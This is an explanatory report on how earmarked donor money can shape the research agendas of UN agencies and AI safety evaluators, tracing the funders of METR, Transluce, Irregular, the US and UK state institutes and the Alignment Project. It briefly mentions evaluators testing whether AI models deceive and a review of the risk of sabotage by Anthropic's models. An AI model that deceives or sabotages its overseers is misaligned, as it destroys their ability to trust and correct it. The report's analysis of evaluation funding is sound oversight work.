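# Earmarked donor funding and the agenda of AI safety bodies: how to judge its influence and limit it

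## Core and earmarked funding, and the bodies that study AI safety

Core funding is money that an organisation may spend on anything within its mandate. Earmarked funding is money that the donor restricts to a named topic, place, unit or project. A health agency with ten million dollars of core funding can choose to spend it on malaria or hospital statistics. If the money is earmarked for malaria, the agency can refuse it but cannot spend it on statistics.

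Most research on the effects of earmarking concerns multilateral organisations, which many states own and govern together. The best-known are the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Bank. Earmarking may also affect AI safety bodies, a much younger group of state institutes and independent organisations that test AI systems or research their risks. Their money comes from governments, philanthropies and, in some cases, the companies whose models they test. Anyone who relies on their reports has reason to ask whether the funders influenced what they study.

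### How donors tie money

*The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation* (Ihl, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counts three kinds of payment to multilateral organisations as core funding: compulsory membership fees, voluntary gifts without restrictions, and the capital that member states put into development banks and funds. UN bodies call the compulsory fee an assessed contribution. Its size depends on the member state's income, according to the OECD's *The landscape of multilateral development co-operation*. (The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD, is a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the main statistics on aid.) Anything a donor chooses to give is a voluntary contribution, and most voluntary contributions to the UN's development work are earmarked.

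Different people also control the two kinds of money. The organisation's governing body, where all the member states have a say, controls the core budget. Weinlich and Baumann, who studied earmarking for the German Development Institute, describe earmarked money as a way around that body. The donor, or a small group of donors, settles the purpose with the organisation's staff, sometimes with a single department or country office. The donor can then trace its contribution from transfer to result, unless several donors have mixed their money. Weinlich and Baumann add that nobody forces an organisation to take earmarked money, so it shares responsibility for what follows, a point that critics of donors tend to leave out.

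Some earmarks are much more restrictive than others. A soft earmark ties money to a broad theme, and a tight one ties it to a particular project or output. Ihl and colleagues sort the restrictions along four dimensions. The two examples of level in the table come from *Earmarked funding to multilateral organisations* (Bosch, Fabregas and Fischer, 2020).

| Dimension | Soft earmark | Tight earmark |
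|---|---|---|
| Topic | Climate change | Responding to loss and damage from climate change |
| Geography | Asia | India |
| Institution | A whole sub-organisation | Particular members of staff |
| Level | A programme, such as the Afghanistan Law and Order Trust Fund | A project, such as better water services for Jordanian communities that host Syrian refugees |

A grant can be softly earmarked in one respect and tightly in another. The Afghan fund left the choice of activities fairly open but tied all the money to one country. It was also a trust fund, a separately managed account for earmarked money from one or more donors. The World Bank paid out $10.1 billion from trust funds in its 2024 financial year.

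Of the four dimensions, level is probably the best guide to who makes the decisions. Bosch and colleagues distinguish programme money, where the donor names an objective and leaves the method to the organisation, from project grants, which specify inputs, activities and outputs in advance. By their count, almost three-quarters of rich countries' earmarked money between 2011 and 2018 went to programmes, which makes earmarking look less restrictive than its reputation, but donors differ widely. Among the biggest donors, Britain gave 78% of its earmarked money to programmes, while Germany gave 64% of its earmarked money to projects.

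The grid fits AI safety bodies fairly well. A philanthropy could pay for research on the misuse of AI in general, or for one test of whether a model gives useful help with a particular pathogen. It could fund a whole research team or one scientist's salary. Geography matters less, though a ministry might restrict its money to models on sale in its own country. The grid fits least well for an evaluator that sells its services, because a contract to test one named model by a given date works like a very tight earmark, though both sides would call it a fee.

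### How much of the money carries an earmark

Members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of rich donor countries, earmarked 32% of the aid they gave to or through multilateral organisations in 2013 and 49% in 2022, according to OECD data used by Ihl and colleagues. Most of the increase came in 2022. The share rose slowly from 32% in 2013 to 38% in 2021, then rose eleven points in a year as earmarked funding grew from $33 billion to $48 billion and core funding fell from $53 billion to $51 billion.

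The OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system* attributes much of that jump to emergency money for the Covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and puts the 2022 peak at 48%. The earmarked share fell to 43% in 2023, then rose to 45% in 2024, the second-highest level on record. Total contributions, core and earmarked, fell by 15% in 2024, to $91.3 billion. The earmarked share has risen over the long term, but the 49% figure comes from an exceptional year.

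The earmarked share of aid can rise without leaving organisations with less unrestricted money. For most of the 2010s, donors mainly earmarked money that they would otherwise have spent through their own aid programmes. Between 2010 and 2021, that direct aid fell from 63% to 55% of rich countries' total aid and earmarked money rose from 11% to 17%, while core contributions stayed near 27%. An organisation in that position gains restricted money while its core funding stays stable, so on paper it can still decide as much as before. But by 2024 core contributions had fallen to 23% of total aid, and the OECD sees a growing risk that earmarked money will displace core money.

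The earmarked share also varies widely between organisations, which system-wide averages don't show. According to Development Initiatives' *Trends in ODA through multilateral organisations* (ODA is official development assistance, or government aid), rich countries earmarked 74% of the money they gave UNDP in 2021, 86% of what they gave WHO and 94% of what they gave the World Food Programme, but only 24% of what they gave the World Bank. The Bank is mainly a lender that raises money on financial markets, and its fund for the poorest countries collects core contributions from donors in regular rounds.

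Published figures for a single organisation can differ widely because they count different funders. By its own accounts, UNDP received $5.04 billion in 2025, of which $442 million was core and the other 91% was earmarked. This share is not comparable with the older figure of 74%, because it includes every funder. Governments of developing countries that pay UNDP to carry out projects at home supplied 28% of the total. On a like-for-like basis, UNDP reports that its core funding fell by 24% in a year, from $581 million. Very little of the money carried the softer kind of earmark. UNDP's thematic funds, its most flexible money after core, received $115 million, while funders tied $1.95 billion to a specific programme or project.

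The earmarked share of UN funding also depends on what is counted. In 2023, core money made up 18.8% of contributions to the UN's development system, according to the UN (2025), so about 81% was earmarked. MOPAN, a network of states that assesses multilateral organisations, puts the earmarked share for the whole UN that year at around 61%. The wider figure includes peacekeeping, which is funded mostly by compulsory dues. A reader comparing two bodies has to check that both percentages cover the same funders and activities.

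### Who tests AI systems

No statistical office seems to collect comparable figures for AI safety bodies, but the field is small enough to list its organisations by name. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed it as of January 2026 and found a handful of specialised private evaluators and a handful of government agencies. The paper is partly an insiders' account, because several of its authors work for evaluators and they drew on their own experience where published evidence was missing. It also argues for more outside auditing.

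Brundage and colleagues name two government agencies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models, before the public could use them. The results are mainly for the agencies' own governments, which want to know early what a model can do. They are also for the developers, who can still fix faults before release. The public can read some of the results in the agencies' reports or in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model.

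Evaluators are non-governmental organisations that test models or assess the companies that make them. The survey lists METR and Apollo Research as non-profits. They can also assess a developer's own reasoning about risk, as METR did when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic had estimated the danger of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues rank that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. SecureBio, another evaluator on their list, specialises in biological risks. Non-profits of this kind often publish their findings, and they write for policymakers and other researchers as well as for the developer.

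Commercial evaluators sell testing as a service. Irregular, for example, is a security company that tests how well models can hack and how well they resist attack. The client gets a detailed report, and outsiders may see a paragraph of it in a system card. Some developers do not name their outside testers. Brundage and colleagues hope that investors and insurers will come to rely on such work, much as shoppers rely on safety marks that manufacturers pay laboratories to award.

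Profit status matters less here than one might expect, because non-profit and commercial evaluators both need the developer's goodwill to see an unreleased model, and some also need its money. Most outside testers can only type questions and read answers, as an ordinary customer would. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a confidential contract, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators can have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them.

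### Agenda bias and findings bias

People who worry about a funder's influence usually have findings bias in mind, where that influence leads a body to falsify or soften the results it reports. The textbook case is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning about as much from it in consulting fees ($27 million) as in audit fees ($25 million). Brundage and colleagues cite the firm's failure as an example of what happens when an auditor cannot afford to displease a client. An AI evaluator would show the same bias if it dropped an alarming result from its report because the developer objected.

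Agenda bias is a funder's influence on which questions a body studies, and it can occur even when the body reports all its findings accurately. Suppose a philanthropy pays an evaluator to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons, and developers pay it to test whether the models can hack. Nobody pays it to study whether users become emotionally dependent on chatbots. After five years, the evaluator may have published every result in full and without error, including several that embarrass its funders, but it would still have no findings on emotional dependence.

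The real field has gaps of this sort. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments concentrate on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave, such as whether they deceive. Assessors have paid comparatively little attention to how developers govern risk, to their safety culture, or to the controls around a model once it is in use. Brundage and colleagues do not blame funders for this, and the pattern alone would not justify doing so. Assessors may lack access to a company's internal workings, or an agreed method for judging its culture. The law may also influence what they assess. For example, the paper's comparison shows that California's and New York's new AI safety laws leave out the category of risk that includes emotional dependence, and that the EU's code of practice covers it only in part. Evidence of agenda bias has to connect the gap to the money, for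 instance by showing that work on a topic shrank when its funding was restricted to something else.

Bias in the agenda and bias in the findings can overlap. A funder who cancels a study after seeing worrying early results, for example, has interfered with both. The distinction is still useful because protections against one kind of bias can fail to prevent the other. A guaranteed right to publish protects existing results but does not ensure that researchers run the tests in the first place.

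Some influence on the agenda is legitimate. A government may reasonably ask its own institute to put cyberattacks first, and a donor who pays for a neglected subject may improve the overall balance. The harm comes when readers treat a lack of findings about a risk as reassurance, or when tested risks crowd out the rest. Dave and colleagues point out that influential AI tests also steer research, and they think it plausible that this effect extends to the failures regulators watch for. If they are right, a funder who chooses what an evaluator measures also has some effect on what developers fix.

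Judging a particular case requires tracing the money and then checking whether the body's priorities changed to match it. Those steps should come before choosing a form of funding, writing rules that keep funders out of the work, and testing whether the rules hold. A donor would use the results to decide whether to earmark a grant and how tightly. A board has to decide which offers to refuse and which decisions to keep from all funders. A ministry may have to choose between relying on an evaluator's reports and paying for the tests missing from them. A journalist who notices that a body has never examined some risk needs to know whether its funders are the reason or whether there is a more ordinary explanation.

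## How an earmarked grant changes what a body works on

A grant earmarked for one topic can leave a body's overall agenda unchanged. If the body already meant to spend that much on the topic, staff can use the grant for the planned work and spend the core money they save on something else. The donor still gets a report on the topic it chose. An earmark changes the agenda when it exceeds what the body would have spent on the topic anyway. It can also change the agenda indirectly, by affecting overheads, planning, staff contracts and which projects staff think are worth proposing.

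### When an earmark binds

Let C be a body's core money, E the money that donors earmark for topic A, and a the share of total spending that the body would give to A if it were free to choose. It would then spend a(C + E) on A. As long as E is no larger than that, core money makes up the difference and the body gets the split it wanted. The earmark binds, meaning that it forces a different split, only if

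E > a(C + E), or equivalently E > aC / (1 − a).

Suppose an evaluator has $10 million of core funding and would like to spend 40% of its total budget, including grants, on biological risks. Grants earmarked for biological risks would force it above that share once they exceeded about $6.7 million.

| Earmarked for biological risks | Total budget | Preferred spending on biological risks | Lowest possible spending on biological risks | Most that can go to other topics |
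|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $4 million | $0 | $10 million |
| $5 million | $15 million | $6 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $30 million | $12 million | $20 million (67%) | $10 million |

If an evaluator has $10 million of core money and wants to spend 40% of its total budget on biological risks, a $5 million grant earmarked for that work lets it reach 40% by adding $1 million of core money. With a $20 million earmarked grant, biological risks would take at least 67% of the budget, however the managers spent the core money.

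Even so, the large grant has not taken money from other topics. The evaluator spent $6 million on them before the grant arrived and can now spend $10 million. The result is different if the donor converted core funding into earmarked funding. A body with $30 million of core funding would have spent $18 million on other topics, but once $20 million of that is earmarked, it can spend at most $10 million on them. Anyone judging a grant therefore needs to know both its size and whether it was new money.

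A body with earmarked grants for several topics can still divide its total budget as it prefers, as long as the earmarks for each topic don't exceed the share it wants to spend on that topic. A high earmarked share is therefore weak evidence of agenda bias on its own. An organisation that gets 90% of its income in earmarked grants may still do roughly what it wants if its donors want the same things.

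UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, routinely offsets earmarks by reallocating flexible funds several times a year, depending on how much earmarked money each operation has received. According to its *Flexible Funding Report 2024* (2025), flexible funds, which include softly earmarked money, came to $1.47 billion in 2024, or 28% of what the agency had available. The agency could use them to fill a gap in one country until earmarked money arrived, then move them elsewhere. The report is partly an appeal for more such money, but it describes the swap in the formula.

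Other agencies have less room to do this. *Earmarking in the multilateral development system* (Weinlich, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) explains that the boards of UN agencies set criteria for allocating core money, generally a country's wealth and state of development, so staff have limited freedom to fill gaps with it. The World Bank has more freedom. In 2017 UNDP's board saw midterm figures showing that the agency had raised only 27% of the money it needed for "thought leadership" but 132% of what it needed for "basic services". Managers who could move money freely between the two would be unlikely to leave such a difference. When applying the formula, it makes sense to exclude from C any core money tied down by existing rules or commitments.

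Ihl and colleagues summarise three assessments by the assessment network MOPAN, one of WHO in 2019 and two of UNHCR, in 2019 and 2024. In all three, MOPAN concluded that earmarks reduced flexibility, mainly because managers could not move money for one disease or region to another need. It also concluded that earmarks made it harder to match funding to the organisation's priorities. MOPAN found that the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which gets most of its budget from earmarked contributions, had similar difficulty fitting projects to its own objectives. UNHCR's case suggests that offsetting has limits even when staff do it all year.

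These assessments draw on documents, surveys and interviews, and agency staff have an obvious interest in asking for money without conditions. But MOPAN's *Assessment of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (2024) describes the network's job as meeting its member countries' need for information, and most of those members are donors, who have little reason to invent complaints about themselves. Linnér and Reinsberg (2026) also report, in *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*, that a rise of 30 percentage points in an organisation's earmarked share is associated with worse systems, procedures and management. They use MOPAN's data, however, so their result does not independently confirm the assessments.

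### Overheads that the grant does not cover

Every project relies on an accounts department, legal advice, internal audit and some of the director's time. UN agencies call these indirect costs and charge a percentage fee on earmarked contributions to pay for them. If the fee is too low, core money has to cover the rest. This causes displacement, the loss of other work when earmarked work uses up overheads, staff or attention.

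Suppose the evaluator charges a fee of 8% on its $20 million of projects on biological risks. UNDP, UNICEF (the UN's children's fund) and the other New York-based funds and programmes adopted that as their common rate in 2014. Suppose also that the projects' indirect costs are 15%, an assumed figure. The fee brings in $1.6 million and the indirect costs are $3 million, so core money must cover the remaining $1.4 million. If managers have moved all their core money out of biological risks, other topics still get $8.6 million. But managers may have left their original $4 million there, perhaps because it pays for a team they don't want to break up. Spending on other topics then falls from $6 million to $4.6 million, and the evaluator does less work on them than before the grant.

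The 15% is well above the agencies' own estimates. Weinlich and colleagues give the rates for 2016, from which the last column here follows.

| Agency | Fee collected | Fee needed to cover indirect costs | Effect on core money of $20 million in projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP | 6.4% | 7.0% | $120,000 loss |
| UNFPA, the population fund | 7.3% | 8.3% | $200,000 loss |
| UNICEF | 6.6% | 5.8% | $160,000 gain |
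| UN Women | 7.1% | 6.6% | $100,000 gain |

The agencies collected less than 8% on average because some contributions qualified for lower rates, older contracts still applied and agency heads granted waivers. Even so, two of the four made a small profit on their overheads.

That is hard to reconcile with *Blessing or Curse*, in which Schmid, Reitzenstein and Hall (2021) studied UNDP and UNICEF and concluded that tightly earmarked money rarely covers overheads. They said that tight earmarks also raise transaction costs, make funding less predictable and increase competition for money. Their evidence on these other effects comes from thirty interviews with staff of ministries and parliaments in donor states, staff of multilateral organisations and outside experts. The interviewees may have been counting costs that the official rates leave out. Weinlich and colleagues' interviewees said that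 most of the 8% supports headquarters, and that country offices charge another 15% to keep running. One donor representative put the real cost of carrying out a project nearer 40%. The gap could therefore be close to zero or very large, depending on which costs one counts, so it is safer to ask a body for its own full costs than to use a UN percentage.

Some core money goes to the donor's topic more directly. UNDP uses its own regular funds to pay part of the cost of donors' projects, ranging from 2% of project budgets in Colombia to 56% in Uganda. This does no harm where UNDP would have chosen the same work. But some donors make this contribution a condition of the grant, in which case the matching money is core in name only and belongs with E in the formula.

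Earmarked grants also take up staff time. Each needs its own negotiation, contract and reports, and a small grant can need as much paperwork as a large one. UNICEF and UN-Habitat, the UN's agency for cities, each reported writing about 3,000 donor reports a year, and some large country offices had to submit one every week. The burden depends heavily on the number of donors, and offices with only three or four told Weinlich and colleagues they saw no problem.

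### Short and unpredictable grants

Ihl and colleagues found in the studies they reviewed that core money mostly follows donors' budget cycles, while earmarked money can arrive at any time of year and last for any length of time. UN agencies nevertheless write four-year plans. In a UN survey, five of nine funds and programmes said that multi-year commitments made up less than a fifth of their revenue.

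A team with a one-year grant needs something to show after a year, and this affects the work it chooses. Weinlich and colleagues argue that short-term funding pushes agencies towards services with quick, measurable results and away from slower work such as changing laws or public attitudes. An evaluator in the same position might run an existing test on each new model and never develop a test for a risk that nobody can yet measure. MOPAN's assessors, drawing on 239 survey responses and 59 interviews, similarly concluded that reliance on earmarked money pushed the International Organization for Migration (IOM) into short projects and left its central functions short of funds. They also found that long-term planning suffered, including early warning and preparation for emergencies.

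An earmarked grant can still be long-term and reliable. Sweden gave three UN agencies softly earmarked support over longer periods, and an evaluation in Ihl and colleagues' review found that this helped the agencies plan strategically. A 2012 study in the same review described earmarked money for humanitarian agencies as relatively stable, but that description is now out of date. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026) reports extraordinary cuts in voluntary funding for the UN's development and humanitarian work in 2025, the largest of them after USAID, the American aid agency, effectively closed. Compulsory dues were also insecure. The United States offered to pay a significant part of its 2026 dues to the UN's regular budget if the Secretary-General carried out nine reforms. A five-year earmarked grant may well make planning easier than core funding that the donor reconsiders every year.

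Agencies can also reduce the problem themselves. The World Food Programme lends money to its own projects until the donor's payment arrives, under two schemes that together can apply to about half its revenue. These loans help when a payment is late but not when a donor declines to renew. The evidence on how shorter grants affect the mix of work comes from interviews, assessments that rely partly on staff, and the agencies' own documents, and none of it measures the size of the effect.

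### Staff on temporary contracts

There are better statistics on staffing. *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations* (Ege and Bauer, 2017) compared the finances and staffing of 15 UN agencies between 2002 and 2015. When voluntary contributions rose, staff numbers rose afterwards. But the more an agency depended on voluntary contributions for its income, the more it later reduced the share of staff with permanent contracts.

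The money changed before the contracts did, which is consistent with managers adapting to uncertain income but does not prove it. Ege and Bauer measured voluntary contributions, which donors often but not always earmark. Agencies had other reasons to avoid permanent contracts, since their boards were pressing for savings and temporary workers do not receive the same social benefits.

WHO came to rely more on temporary staff and outside contractors between 2013 and 2016, according to figures in Weinlich and colleagues. The share of its staff on temporary appointments rose from 12% to 20%, while the share on continuing appointments fell from 61% to 54%. The number of people working on contracts outside the regular staff rose from 528 in 2014 to 970 in 2016. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa occurred during this period and would have required temporary staff under any funding system, so earmarking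 probably explains only part of the change.

None of these figures shows that temporary staff work on different topics from permanent staff, but a connection is plausible. An agency with high turnover loses expertise, and specialists are more likely to stay in fields where one grant follows another. After a few years, the agency may be unable to take up a neglected subject even if it has core money to pay for the work, because nobody on staff knows the field. People on short contracts also have a personal reason to look for whatever a donor will fund next.

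### Proposals written with donors in mind

A donor can influence what a body works on without rejecting any proposals if staff already know which ones it is likely to fund. Weinlich and colleagues found that UN country offices commonly base their strategies and fundraising plans on an analysis of donors. The more closely a project matches a donor's priorities, the more likely the donor is to fund it and to earmark the money tightly. Where project grants pay salaries, staff have a strong interest in winning the next grant, and a country director whose office shrinks has worse prospects of promotion. In Nigeria, the researchers found that UN agencies were eager to work on migration, a political priority of European donors there.

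Of the five mechanisms, only anticipation rests on interviews alone. Weinlich and colleagues drew on 187 interviews, but they call their evidence on individual fundraisers anecdotal. Many UN staff spoke frankly about their own agencies' appetite for grants, and such an unflattering admission makes their accounts somewhat more credible, although they were even more critical of other agencies. But interviews cannot show how many projects staff never proposed. The newest synthesis, by Baumann and Reinsberg (2025) in *Pathologies in the United Nations Development System*, uses 53 interviews and 28 evaluation reports. It links earmarking to duplicated effort, poor coordination and projects that fit badly. These are problems of effectiveness, and an agency can have all of them without having changed its topics to please a donor.

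Staff may also propose what donors fund because the donors have convinced them of its value. Earmarked grants bring in new ideas, and boards have sometimes adopted themes that donors first promoted through trust funds. All four innovative projects in UNDP's annual report for 2017 had earmarked funding. Outsiders can't easily tell an agency that changed its mind from one that changed its proposals to get funding, since both write the same proposals.

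The binding test is also less reliable when a body anticipates what donors will fund. If the evaluator's managers see where the grants are and write a new strategy that gives biological risks 70% of the budget instead of 40%, their preferred spending on the topic rises to $21 million out of $30 million. The $20 million grant then no longer binds, although only the strategy has changed. Weinlich and colleagues raise the same concern about UN country plans, which may reflect donors' wishes before any project begins. A check for agenda bias therefore needs a standard that the funders did not influence, such as the strategy from before the grant or an independent estimate of which risks matter most.

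## Tracing who pays an AI safety body and on what conditions

Before anyone can compare a body's agenda with its funders' wishes, they have to know who the funders are. Many AI safety bodies publish a list of supporters. Such lists often leave out how much each supporter gave, what restrictions came with the money and whether the donor owns part of a company that the body tests. Tracing fills those gaps in five steps:

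1. List every source of income, along with in-kind support, meaning help other than money, such as free model use, computing power or access to unreleased models.
2. Follow each sum back through charities and pooled funds to the person, company or government that first gave it, and note who chose the recipient along the way.
3. Record whether that original donor owns shares in an AI developer, works for one or sells to one.
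4. Grade the restriction, from core money through soft earmarks to tight ones.
5. Divide the largest source by total income, for the largest single donor and again for the largest group of donors with a common interest.

The last step is to calculate both each donor's share of the body's income and the combined share from donors whose money depends on the same company. If twenty employees of one developer each supply 2% of an evaluator's income, no single donor looks important, but 40% of the budget depends on how well that company does.

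One year's accounts can also mislead. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, drawing on its reserves. The 2023 donors were therefore still funding its work in 2024, though they may have given nothing that year. Averaging income over about three years gives a fairer picture of who funds a body that relies on a few large grants.

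### Three evaluators

Donations supply nearly all of METR's income. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, several pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which let it use their models without charge. METR publishes no figures for the donations or the tokens, so the fifth step is impossible.

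The second step still turns up a link to an investor in an AI company. Some of METR's money came on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a backer of that fund, and Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. METR's ban covers employees of AI companies but not investors in them, so it allows this money. METR's list doesn't show how much money there was or whether it was earmarked.

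Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for examining them, accepts money that METR would refuse. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it was unrestricted. Transluce received no money from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

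Because the gifts carry no earmark, the remaining risk is that staff avoid projects that might annoy the donors. The policy doesn't give the number of donors behind the 32%, and one donor who could withdraw a third of the budget would be a much greater worry than thirty with different opinions. It also doesn't break down the other 62%.

Transluce looks more compromised than METR on these figures, but this is partly because it has published percentages, which readers can use to measure its dependence on developers' staff. Readers have only METR's word that its equivalent number is zero. METR's free tokens may be worth a great deal or very little.

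Commercial evaluators are the hardest to trace because a private company does not have to publish its income by client. Irregular, the security company, sells its tests to developers, so the stake in the third step is obvious. Anyone relying on its work would still have to ask what share of its income comes from its largest client, whether its fees depend on renewal and whether its investors also hold shares in a developer.

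| | METR | Transluce | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | 38% from staff of two developers in 2025; source of the rest not itemised | Fees from clients |
| In-kind support | Model access and free tokens from developers | May accept computing credits; discloses them in the research that uses them | Model access needed for each test |
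| Stakes in developers | No gifts from developers' staff; one route leads to an Anthropic investor | Staff of Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%) | Developers are clients |
| Earmark | Not stated for donations; contract covers loss-of-control risks | None on the 38% | Very tight |
| Largest source | Unknown | Anthropic staff as a group, at least 32%; largest single donor unknown | Unknown |

### Budgets of the state institutes

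A state institute's funding is simple to trace, since it comes from taxpayers through a ministry. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American centre in the 2026 financial year. By comparison, the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, received $1.85 billion in all and $55 million for AI research and measurement, according to members of Congress in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

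A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work set out for it in the government's AI Action Plan. At $10 million, the centre has to leave most of that work undone, and whoever chooses which tasks come first decides its agenda. IFP also suggests attaching a foundation to the parent institute to fund recruitment and partnerships with industry. The centre, which has one public funder, would then have several private ones too, and its funding would have to be traced again.

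When one government supplies the whole budget, the largest source's share is always 100%, so the reporting lines are more informative. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formally remained an independent division of the Commerce Department, and the reported change would not appear in any budget.

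The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is better off. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. This sum is on top of an existing budget, so it is not the institute's total funding. The base budget belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new government decided to disband in 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. One member of the House of Lords warned that the replacement department would need twelve months to settle in, and asked for assurances that the institute would not lose momentum. Reorganising a ministry can unintentionally change an institute's agenda, even if the grant stays the same.

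AISI also depends on developers for access to their models, and it tells prospective recruits that it has "priority access to top models". In-kind support can change a body's funding profile considerably, depending on how it is valued. The same Treasury package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab receives all the credits and they are counted at face value, the two companies will supply two-thirds of its £300 million. But face value is the price the companies charge, which is more than it costs them to run the models. If the cost were a fifth of the price, an assumed figure, their contribution would be £40 million out of £140 million, or 29%. If the credits were not counted, their share would be zero.

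The right figure of the three depends on the question. Cost to the donor is a fair guide to how much the donor gives up. The full price is a better guide to the lab's dependence, because a lab that has planned £200 million of experiments around two companies' models would have to pay that price if the credits stopped. Credits also act as a tight earmark, whatever the agreement says, because the lab cannot use them to hire a virologist or run a third company's model.

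For the EU, the payments that can be traced are outgoing. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, pays METR for technical help assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR describes this as a small part of its income and gives no amount.

### The Alignment Project

AISI spends public money, but it also runs a fund that companies and philanthropies contribute to. The fund, called the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers to study alignment, the problem of building AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI later announced six more backers and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

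| Joined | Public bodies | Companies | Philanthropies, research institutes and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch | AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund |
| With the first grants | Australian AI Safety Institute | OpenAI, Microsoft | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

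AISI's *The Alignment Project* still listed all sixteen as supporters in August 2026. The only individual sum in the announcement is OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is 21% of the total and almost half of the second instalment. AISI's own contribution may be larger or smaller, so OpenAI could be the biggest single backer or one of the biggest. The four companies together gave at least 21% of the total, but there is no way to tell how much more.

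The total is slightly uncertain. AISI's announcement describes £27 million as the funding available, while its later page refers to over £27 million already awarded. *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), describes the project as distributing "up to £27m". Whether the money has been promised or paid matters because a funder has more influence while instalments are still due than after paying in full.

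The companies do not choose the projects. AISI judged more than 800 applications from 466 institutions on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed full proposals, and 60 won grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection and would only increase the number of teams supported, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

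That is a reasonably strong arrangement, and it restricts the money only by theme. A backer of the Alignment Project has paid for alignment research and cannot specify a method or a result. The theme still excludes other topics, so none of the £27 million could go to studying emotional dependence on chatbots or the safety culture of the companies that contributed. AISI's staff also spent time helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. This can displace other work, although AISI may well consider it worthwhile.

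A panel of advisers guides the fund's research focus. One of them, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which was among the fund's first 60 recipients. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the published descriptions do not show whether advisers have any say over individual grants. Still, anyone tracing a safety body's funding should list the people who guide a fund as well as its donors.

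The Alignment Project also complicates METR's profile. METR names AISI as a funder, and AISI runs this fund, which contains money from OpenAI and Anthropic. If METR's AISI money came from the fund, some of it would have originated with companies whose money METR does not take. Nothing either body has published suggests that it did. AISI publishes the full list of grantees, so readers can check in a few minutes, but few would think to do so after reading that a government had paid.

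AISI had planned to take applications for a second round in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Funders across the field

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping, examined whether the same few donors recur, which individual profiles cannot show. It linked each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 of developers' public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders.

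Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Outside evaluators did the other 166 or so, and the same ones appear across different developers. Some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. A small set of philanthropies, companies and governments supplies much of the funding.

Some repetition would occur by chance because the field has few evaluators and few funders. The mapping therefore compared the actual pattern with what chance alone would produce and found significantly more concentration. This is good evidence that the funders cluster but weaker evidence about influence, because a funder that appears behind forty evaluations may have paid for half of each one or only a hundredth. The mapping also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses evaluators that system cards leave unnamed and funders who gave anonymously.

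Developers decided what to test in 68% of the evaluations they cite, and that would still be true if every outside body had perfect funding. This figure deserves more attention than it tends to get in arguments about who pays the evaluators.

### Coefficient Giving and the $336 million

The best-known of the recurring funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It advises wealthy donors on where to give, and its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety and that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it admitted that it had been slow to see the growing value of technical safety research.

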